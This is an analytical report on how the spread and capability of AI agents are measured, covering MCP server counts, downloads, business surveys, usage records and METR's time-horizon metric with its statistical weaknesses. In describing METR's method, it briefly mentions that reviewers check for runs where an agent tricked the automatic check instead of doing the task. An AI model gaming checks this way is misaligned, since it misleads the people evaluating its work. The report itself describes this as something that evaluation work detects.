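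The official registry has grown fastest in recent months. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, which implies a doubling time of about 2.4 months. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a running tracker kept by one person, lists 64,935 for November. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project opened the registry only in September 2025, as a preview, and in February 2026 it was still about a tenth the size of Smithery. Some of the later growth must therefore be existing servers that registered late.

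Many of the listed servers do not run. Afsar drew 400 at random from those in the official registry that users install through NPM, and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Of these, 48.8% started and responded correctly, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed to start or respond. A few of the failures might have worked on a second attempt. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 66.7% passed the same test, so studies of popular servers overstate how many servers work. A year earlier, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had classed over half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of low value.

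Servers on the internet also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 live servers in July 2026, and Afsar notes that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared between scans within three days. A running total would not show these losses.

Working tools also duplicate one another. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools that send an email through Gmail. They grouped 953,172 tools by function and found 58,915 distinct capabilities, an average of 16 tools for each. About three-quarters of the tools had at least 20 alternatives. Another tool for sending Gmail messages would raise the count of tools without letting agents do anything new. The number of distinct capabilities would be a better measure of what published tools let agents do, but it has been counted only once, so there is no trend yet.

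### Downloads, configurations and tool calls

Downloads are a closer measure of use than listings, but Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth, to download data. The data count installations rather than tool calls. A script that sets up a fresh virtual machine for each of 100 jobs can produce 100 downloads, while a server installed once can handle thousands of tool calls. Stein therefore uses downloads to track relative trends, not to estimate absolute use. He cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what they depend on every day.

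Downloads also cover a shrinking part of the market. In the 39 days between Afsar's two counts, servers that agents can reach only over the internet rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the official registry and overtook those that users can only install. If users switch from an installed server to a hosted one, downloads fall even though use is unchanged. Public data miss the servers that companies build for themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that promotes MCP, reports that teams connect agents every day to wikis and customer databases behind corporate firewalls.

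The download figures that circulate online are hard to combine. Nordic APIs cites an estimate of 67 million server downloads in April 2026. That estimate covers all servers that people install, while Stein's figure of 14 million for February covers only those he could match, so the nearly fivefold difference does not measure growth over the two months. *The Complete Guide* withdrew two older figures, 100,000 downloads in November 2024 and 8 million by April 2025, because its author could not trace them to a primary source.

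The guide now tracks downloads of the software kits developers use to build MCP programs. Monthly downloads rose by roughly a third, from nearly 500 million in July 2026 to about 656 million in November. The July figure may include more programming languages, so the real increase could be larger. Even so, downloads appear to be growing far more slowly than the official registry.

To let a project's agents use a server, developers name it in a configuration file. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 of these entries in public projects and matched 5,975 to a known server. Unlike a listing, an entry shows that a developer chose the server, though the agent may never have called it.

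Only the companies that run agents or servers can count tool calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, doubling about once a month. Monthly calls to Resend, an email service, doubled between July and August to more than a million. These figures are the best evidence that agents use the tools, and download data would show little of this growth.

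The call counts do not measure how many people use the tools. The foundation gives no absolute number for ChatGPT, and OpenAI was changing how its users find and use connected tools during this period. One request can also set off several calls. To prepare a user for a meeting, ChatGPT might check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open documents in Google Drive. If the average number of calls per request rose from one to four between January and August, a 98-fold rise in calls would mean about a 25-fold rise in requests.

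## Business surveys and records of use

Surveys ask organisations whether they use agents, and for 2025 alone the results range from about 1% to 62%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what was asked and who answered. Companies that supply agents can also measure their customers' use, but each has data only on its own customers.

### Experimenting and scaling

The 62% comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI. For *The state of AI in 2025*, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,993 people between 25 June and 29 July 2025. Of these, 23% said their organisation was scaling agents somewhere, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting with them.

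In McKinsey's scheme, "experimenting" covers any use or early testing, "piloting" means a first use case in the business, and "scaling" means a wider rollout. An organisation could therefore count towards the 62% if one employee had briefly tested an agent. Scaling in one business function was enough to count towards the 23%, and no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling in any single function.

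For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents. The question began "To what extent is your organization using AI agents" and asked about each function in turn. Agents were defined as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow".

| Use of agents | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Same group, 2026 | Smaller organisations, 2025 | Same group, 2026 |
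|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| None | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

When the two groups are combined by number of respondents, about 64% were at least experimenting with agents in 2026, barely more than the 62% in 2025. The share scaling agents rose from 23% to about 29%, almost entirely because of large organisations. Few large organisations were new to agents, since the share of them with none fell by only three points. Growth therefore seems to have nearly stopped if measured only by the share at least experimenting, even though large organisations were moving from trials to wider use.

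The levels are less reliable than the trend. McKinsey counts respondents rather than companies, and 36% of those in 2026 worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, a far larger share than such companies make up in any economy. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but this does not correct the imbalance. The comparison between years is more reliable because 552 people answered both surveys. Tinkoff and colleagues checked their staffing findings against this group, and the results matched.

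### Official surveys

Government statisticians reach many more small businesses. The US Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each one to reply every 12 weeks for a year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). About 117,000 replied between November 2025 and February 2026, when the bureau added extra questions on AI. Statistics Canada and Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) run similar surveys. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used telephone interviews for its *AI Adoption Research*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

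| Survey | Who answered | What counted as using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses with employees, outside farming | Use in any business function, last two weeks | 18%, winter 2025–26 |
| NBER | Senior executives, US part | Some current use | 78%, winter 2025–26 |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses | Use to produce goods or deliver services, last 12 months | 19.2%, spring 2026 |
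| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more employees | Use of AI technologies | 35%, June 2026 |
| DSIT | 3,500 UK businesses | Use of at least one AI technology | 16%, early 2025 |

The two US figures cover the same winter and differ by a factor of more than four. Company size explains part of the gap. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees as much as a bank with 50,000, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. Informal use also contributes, because workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes where the firm had not adopted it, and an executive may count that as the company using AI.

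Even a very large sample can mislead if few businesses reply. With 117,000 replies, random error is a fraction of a percentage point, but only about 10% of the businesses surveyed replied. Suppose 18% of those that replied used AI and only 10% of the others did. The true rate would be about 11%, but the survey would estimate 18% unless the bureau's weights corrected for the difference.

Changes in survey wording are a bigger problem for measuring growth. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that 10% said yes in the last survey with that wording. The bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers using a chatbot to draft marketing emails. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate between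 17% and 20% from December to May. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to almost double within weeks, so the Federal Reserve (2026) marks the change beneath its chart.

The Canadian and British series are better evidence of growth. Canada's share was 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024, so it doubled about every 14 or 15 months. In Britain, The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports a rise from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, a doubling time of about 21 months. More British companies adopted AI, but the ONS found little change since 2023 in the average number of AI technologies each adopter used, which was 1.6.

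All these questions concern AI in general, but DSIT's survey, carried out between February and May 2025, also covered agents. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 7% of the businesses that used any AI used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. Technopolis, one of the two firms that carried out the research, lists agentic AI as the least used type.

McKinsey found 62% only a few months later. Company size cannot explain the difference. Among large British businesses, 36% used AI, and if 7% of those used agents, that would be only about 2.5% of all large businesses. McKinsey counted early tests, included other countries and probably attracted respondents interested in AI. The British figure is the better guide to how many ordinary businesses used agents in 2025.

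### KPMG's quarterly survey

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys US executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. It has published a figure for agent deployment every quarter since early 2025.

| Quarter | Organisations that had deployed agents |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | 54% |
| Q2 2026 | 53% |
| Q3 2026 | 62% |

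The 33% comes from HRO Today's *Business Leaders Preparing for Agentic AI Transformation*, and the 42% from KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). KPMG's next survey report, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q4 2025* (2026), compared 26% with the first quarter's 11% and called it more than double, without mentioning the 42% in between. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) then reported a rise from 33% to 54%, leaving out the intervening results, and dated the 33% to 2024, apparently a year too early. Someone who read only one of these documents would see uninterrupted growth.

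The fall to 26% may come from a change in how many answers each respondent could give. CIO Dive reports that in the third quarter of 2025, 57% of organisations were piloting agents and 10% were exploring them. With the 42% that had deployed agents, the total is 109%, so some respondents must have given more than one answer. In the fourth quarter, deployment and piloting together came to only 88%. If KPMG had begun to accept only one answer per respondent, a company with one agent in service and another in testing could have moved from "deployed" to "piloting". Random variation is a less likely cause because, with 200 respondents in each round, a 16-point fall would be more than three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.

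The meaning of "deployed" also shifted. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) got its 54% figure for deployment by adding three answers: 40% were scaling or deploying agents, 9% were orchestrating several, and 6% were developing multi-agent systems. A company in the last group might not yet have had any agents in use.

KPMG's second-quarter figure of 53% comes from a survey of 204 executives (*AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism*, 2026). *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) describes the latest figure, 62%, as companies "deploying or developing" agents. If about as many executives answered the latest survey, the rise from 53% to 62% could be due to chance.

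KPMG's results for single industries vary even more. Among asset managers and private equity firms, about 100 of which respond each quarter, the share deploying agents rose from 24% to 39% and then fell to 19% between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Companies do not install and remove agents on that scale in six months. The whole series is evidence of a large rise since early 2025, but its changes from one quarter to the next mean little.

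### What developers report

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and the share using them every day rose from 14% to 37%. At these rates, daily use doubles about every nine months and any use about every 13 months.

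The daily figure is more informative because it excludes people who only tried an agent once. Among respondents who used agents at all, the share who used them daily rose from about 45% to 63%. However, programmers who visit Stack Overflow probably use agents much more than other workers do, and respondents may have applied the word "agent" to quite different tools. Most respondents (63%) rarely or never let their agents complete a task without human intervention, so a strict definition of autonomy would exclude much of this use.

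### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat seemed to show companies becoming more cautious about changes to production systems, the live software that their customers and staff depend on. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents either already let some changes go ahead based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

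The 56% includes the 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for particular low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that were working towards it. A company's records could confirm that it already allows the changes, but managers can quickly drop a plan. Plumb does not divide July's 75% in the same way, so the whole fall might come from abandoned plans, with no company withdrawing permission from an agent already in service.

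Intentions can be poor predictors of what companies do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but a year later 14% said it had.

Sampling noise alone probably does not explain the fall. August had 140 respondents, and 16% of their organisations deployed no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118 respondents whose organisations did. In a random sample of that size, the 95% margin around 56% would be about nine points either way. If July's group was equally large, the margin around the 19-point fall would be about 12 points, so the real fall would be between roughly 7 and 31 points.

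Neither group was a random sample, though. Both were made up of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the August group was separate from July's. The share with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% to 53%, but that cannot account for the fall, because these buyers were more permissive than the other respondents. In July, 88% of them allowed or planned to allow unreviewed changes, compared with an implied figure of about 65% for everyone else. If attitudes in both groups had stayed the same, the larger share of buyers in August would have raised the overall figure to about 77%.

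Another result suggests that the groups did differ in some other way. The share using OpenAI's tools for evaluating agents rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and large organisations rarely adopt software that quickly. If the August group contained more OpenAI customers, it may also have differed in its attitude to human review. Surveying the July respondents again would have shown whether their views had changed or whether the difference came from the sample.

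### Whom the records cover

Usage records aren't distorted by faulty memories or optimistic plans, as surveys can be, but they cover only people who use the product being studied. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, for example, leaves out people who use Codex instead. Experienced users in the study gave the agent more freedom, which may be partly because people who disliked or distrusted it had stopped using it early on.

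OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, found that tool calls accounted for about 15% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) by late 2025. Its records exclude purchases that developers make directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Agents' share of tokens also overstates their share of tasks, because an agent's prompt grows with every step. One agent working through 50 steps can use far more tokens than 50 people asking one question each.

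Perplexity's data on browser agents cover people who chose to use its products, so they can show what early adopters do with these agents but not how many people in the wider population want one.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, up to March 2026. Its sample of workers six months after adoption spans more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. Use grew both because more firms signed up and because existing customers used the product more. A yes-or-no survey question would not distinguish between these two causes. The records omit companies that chose another supplier and employees who used personal accounts. They also measure general use of ChatGPT, most of which may not involve agents.

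People can inflate usage records too. KPMG found that 41% of executives would consider "token-maxxing", the use of leaderboards and incentives to get employees to consume more tokens. Giving an agent a pointless task would raise the total as much as giving it a useful one.

### Salesforce's 119%

Salesforce sells business software and Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Its *New Agentic Enterprise Index Shows 119% Agent Growth* reports that the number of agents its "first-mover" customers created and deployed grew by 119% in the first half of 2025. Only businesses with agents in service in every month of that period qualified as first movers.

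This rule excludes every customer that stopped using the product. Suppose 100 companies start the year with ten agents each, or 1,000 in total. By June, 60 have abandoned the product and the other 40 have 22 agents each. The total has fallen to 880, but an index covering only those 40 companies shows growth of 120%. The rule also excludes customers that joined after January, so growth across the whole platform could have been higher or lower than 119%.

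The number of agents is a weak measure of activity. Salesforce reports that the number of actions agents completed grew by an average of 80% a month. Over six months, that would compound to about a 34-fold increase, while the number of agents only slightly more than doubled. Such rapid growth is common when a customer moves from a small test to live service, and it cannot last long. Over the same period, the share of conversations that agents passed to a human rose from 22% in the first quarter to 32% in the second. Salesforce attributes this to agents better judging when a person was needed, but customers may also have been giving agents harder cases, or more attempts may have failed.

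Salesforce also extrapolated some of its figures to the broader market and warns that the results do not indicate its own performance. The results do not measure sales growth or the use of agents in business generally.

### Pilots, revenue and lasting use

Most surveys cannot show what happened to individual pilots. In McKinsey's results, the share of smaller organisations experimenting or piloting was 37% in both 2025 and 2026. These could be the same organisations making no progress, or new ones replacing others that had given up. Among large organisations, the share experimenting or piloting fell by ten percentage points while the share scaling rose by 13, which suggests that more trials led to wider use than were abandoned.

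Surveys of people who build agents probably miss many failures, because people whose projects have closed have less reason to take part. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews. Only 111 of the survey respondents reported how far their agent had progressed, and only 35 reported how many people used it.

In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI before release said that at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. The figure counts organisations with at least one failure, so it does not measure how often agents fail. Blake repeats Gartner's warning that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, but this is a forecast, not a count of failures.

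Financial returns have not kept pace with adoption. In 2026, 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had contributed something to operating profit, about the same as the 39% a year earlier. One in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. A company can use agents heavily without a measurable gain in profit, particularly if the main benefit is faster work, but the operating costs are a reason to stop using them.

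Revenue from agent products would be a stricter test of use than a survey, since customers seldom keep paying for something they do not use. But a year-long contract still brings in revenue after employees lose interest, and a subscription that includes both a chatbot and an agent brings in the same amount whichever one they use. Where suppliers charge by the token, revenue also rises when agents use more tokens to do the same work. Measuring growth in agents would require suppliers to report agent revenue separately, along with the number of paying customers and the share who renew.

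The best measure of sustained use would track every customer that launched its first agent in a given month, including those that later quit. The supplier would report what share still had agents completing tasks after six and twelve months, and how many tasks each agent completed. Comparing customers that started in January with those that started in July would show whether agents were becoming easier to keep in use.

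Of the published figures for individual workers, the rise in daily use in Stack Overflow's survey, from 14% to 37%, comes closest to measuring continued use. For organisations, McKinsey's figure for the share of large companies scaling agents is more useful than its 62% figure. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither follows a fixed group from its first trial.

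## The length of task that agents can complete

METR, a non-profit research group, measures the capability of AI agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates that the time horizon of the leading models rose from under four minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in the second half of 2026. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Agents doing real research work at OpenAI and Google manage only much shorter tasks.

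### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. It takes five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic check on the result. A task might ask for a working function or a trained classifier.
2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours count as two hours.
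3. An agent attempts every task, usually six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the automatic check instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

Version 1.1 of the task suite, from January 2026, has 228 tasks of up to about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

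The curve is S-shaped like the logistic curve for growth, but it falls from left to right, and its horizontal axis is the length of the task instead of the date:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical model, gives the solution for any success rate p:

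t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the term in brackets is 1, so t = h. At p = 0.8 it is 1/4. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1:

| Human time for the task | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes. With β = 0.5, success falls more gradually, and the 80% horizon drops to 120 × (1/4)² = 7.5 minutes, although the 50% horizon is still two hours.

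The 80% horizon is calculated from h and β, which fix the whole curve, rather than measured separately. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) points out that if an agent improves only on long tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that the logistic curve is also a convenience, not a theory of why agents fail. The paper also fitted an exponential decay, which would be expected if an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Under that curve, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.32). On mathematical puzzles, the two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave roughly similar horizons.

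A model with a 50% chance of completing tasks of a given length will often fail again when it retries a task it has failed. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if attempts were independent.

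The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The human times are for capable newcomers to the project, such as freelance contractors. Each task is a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row would still count as a one-hour task.

### The estimates from 2025 to 2026

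In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the series in January 2026 using more tasks. It also moved the tests to different software, which had only a small effect.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
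| 2023 onwards | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the three oldest models. In the second row the doubling time fell by a fifth, although no agent had improved between the two columns. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but the size of the change shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

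The next table gives estimates for some of the leading models. The first five are from version 1.1 as published in January, before METR removed a penalty term in March that it had mistakenly left in the fit.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
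| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left only a handful of failures for estimating its limit. METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, and when a resample leaves out two or three of those failures, the estimated horizon rises sharply.

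Adding more long tasks made METR's estimates more precise, but only for a while. In the original suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which reduced the ratio to 2.3. For Opus 4.6, one release later, the ratio was 5.5. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

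The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the series with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A drawback of the longer tasks is that most of their human times are estimates. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

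Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both compare the 3.6 months with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to the original chart. But the headline figure in 2025 was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. Readers of these articles would therefore miss most of the fall from seven months to 3.6.

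### Whether the growth accelerated

The doubling times in the January table are shorter for more recent models, which suggests acceleration, but all three rows include the same models from 2024 and 2025. Comparing periods that don't overlap is a cleaner test. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 17-fold in just over 23 months, doubling every 5.7 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it grew 5.3-fold in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

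*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reported a similar change on the original suite by August 2025, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The growth rate therefore probably rose between 2023 and 2025.

There is little sign that growth sped up further in 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5, and if a working week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 2.9 times in that period, or about once every three months. Given the different tasks and the rounding, that is not meaningfully different from 3.7 months or the update's 3.6. The update's doubling time is longer than the 88.6 days (2.9 months) that METR gave in January for models since 2024, but this doesn't show a slowdown, because both the tasks and the period had changed.

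The shape of the horizon's growth curve is harder to determine. METR reports that for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that accelerates to infinity by a fixed date). It also rejects a logistic curve, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. The data can therefore support a faster growth rate in 2025 than in 2023 without showing whether the rate will keep rising. An explanation for the change, such as more computing power for training, would help more in predicting the future rate than fitting another curve.

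### Equal multiples and unequal steps

The steps from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to five hours are the same height on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are also equally hard for AI. They kept METR's data but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Instead, they used a flexible curve that could bend to fit the results but could never fall.

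The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task was only slightly harder for models than a two-minute one, so an agent that could do two-minute tasks needed little improvement to do half-hour ones. Outside that range the relation was close to a straight line. To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, mostly because they better predicted the results of models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

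This weakens claims about particular multiples more than it weakens the trend. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into hours. After simple rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. The match also means that the faster growth in 2025 was not an artefact of the flat stretch, because a bend in one series would appear in the other.

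The longer tasks are a greater worry because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or steep stretch. If week-long tasks are barely harder for an agent than two-day tasks, a small improvement could raise the horizon from two days to a week.

Errors in the human times are a separate problem. METR treats each time as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or one person's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable:

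- Uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successes, which leaves out people who would have needed longer.

METR itself suspects an error in the opposite direction, because an employee who knew the project would work faster than its contractors did.

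The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor cancels out, though an error that grows with task length does not. Suppose the times for short tasks are right, but a task that experts estimate at 40 hours really takes 20. There would be one fewer doubling between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the average doubling time would rise from 4.4 to 5 months. Measured only from Opus 4.5, it would rise from about 3.2 to nearly 5 months, and growth in 2026 would look slower than in 2025. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause a bias of this kind. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

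### Tasks that require judgment

A program could check the result of every task in the earlier suites. Developers can also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each success. Part of the growth in the horizon may therefore be specific to work with checkable answers. Some work, such as choosing a research direction, has no checkable answer or has one only years later.

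For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models made some progress on the design task. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. These ratings cannot be plotted on the time-horizon chart because they include neither a success rate nor the time a human would need. METR has too few judgment tasks to say how fast models are improving at them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread gradually like other technologies, welcomed the move to more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

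These results limit what we can infer from the 3.6-month doubling time but don't contradict it, because it describes a different kind of work. A researcher's week includes both kinds, so an agent that can write a week's worth of code may still need someone to decide which code is worth writing.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published data in *Research acceleration* (2026) on the work its staff give to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, the software that runs trained models.

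Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to calculate the length of task that agents could complete with 80% reliability. Faisal reports Naam's results as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam concludes that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice.

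An 80% horizon of 16 minutes and 46% success on tasks of two to four hours both fit METR's formula if the curve is flat enough. If the longer tasks typically take 170 minutes, β is about 0.65 and the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. This rough calculation assumes that both figures describe the same agents and the same mix of work. The choice of threshold makes a large difference. METR's 50% horizon of a working week is 150 times OpenAI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes, but only about 18 times the 50% horizon estimated here for OpenAI.

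An 18-fold gap is still large, and the type of task probably accounts for much of it. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check. Work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and existing code, and colleagues decide whether the result is good enough. METR later found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

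The two sets of human times may also measure different things. Suppose a bug takes an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes to fix because she wrote the code, while a contractor new to the project would need two hours. If an agent fixes it, the fix would count as a 15-minute task in OpenAI's data and a two-hour task under METR's method.

The mix of work helps explain why the curve is so flat. If agents nearly always succeed at one kind of half-hour task and nearly always fail at another, length barely predicts the outcome, and β is low. A low β hardly affects the 50% horizon but makes the 80% horizon much shorter, as in the example with 30 and 7.5 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid work, so the curve would probably be flat outside AI companies too.

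Some real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file or an experiment that could never have worked. Naam discusses this as an objection to his argument. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the agent in the first example had a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1 on possible tasks, the impossible tasks alone would cut its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5.

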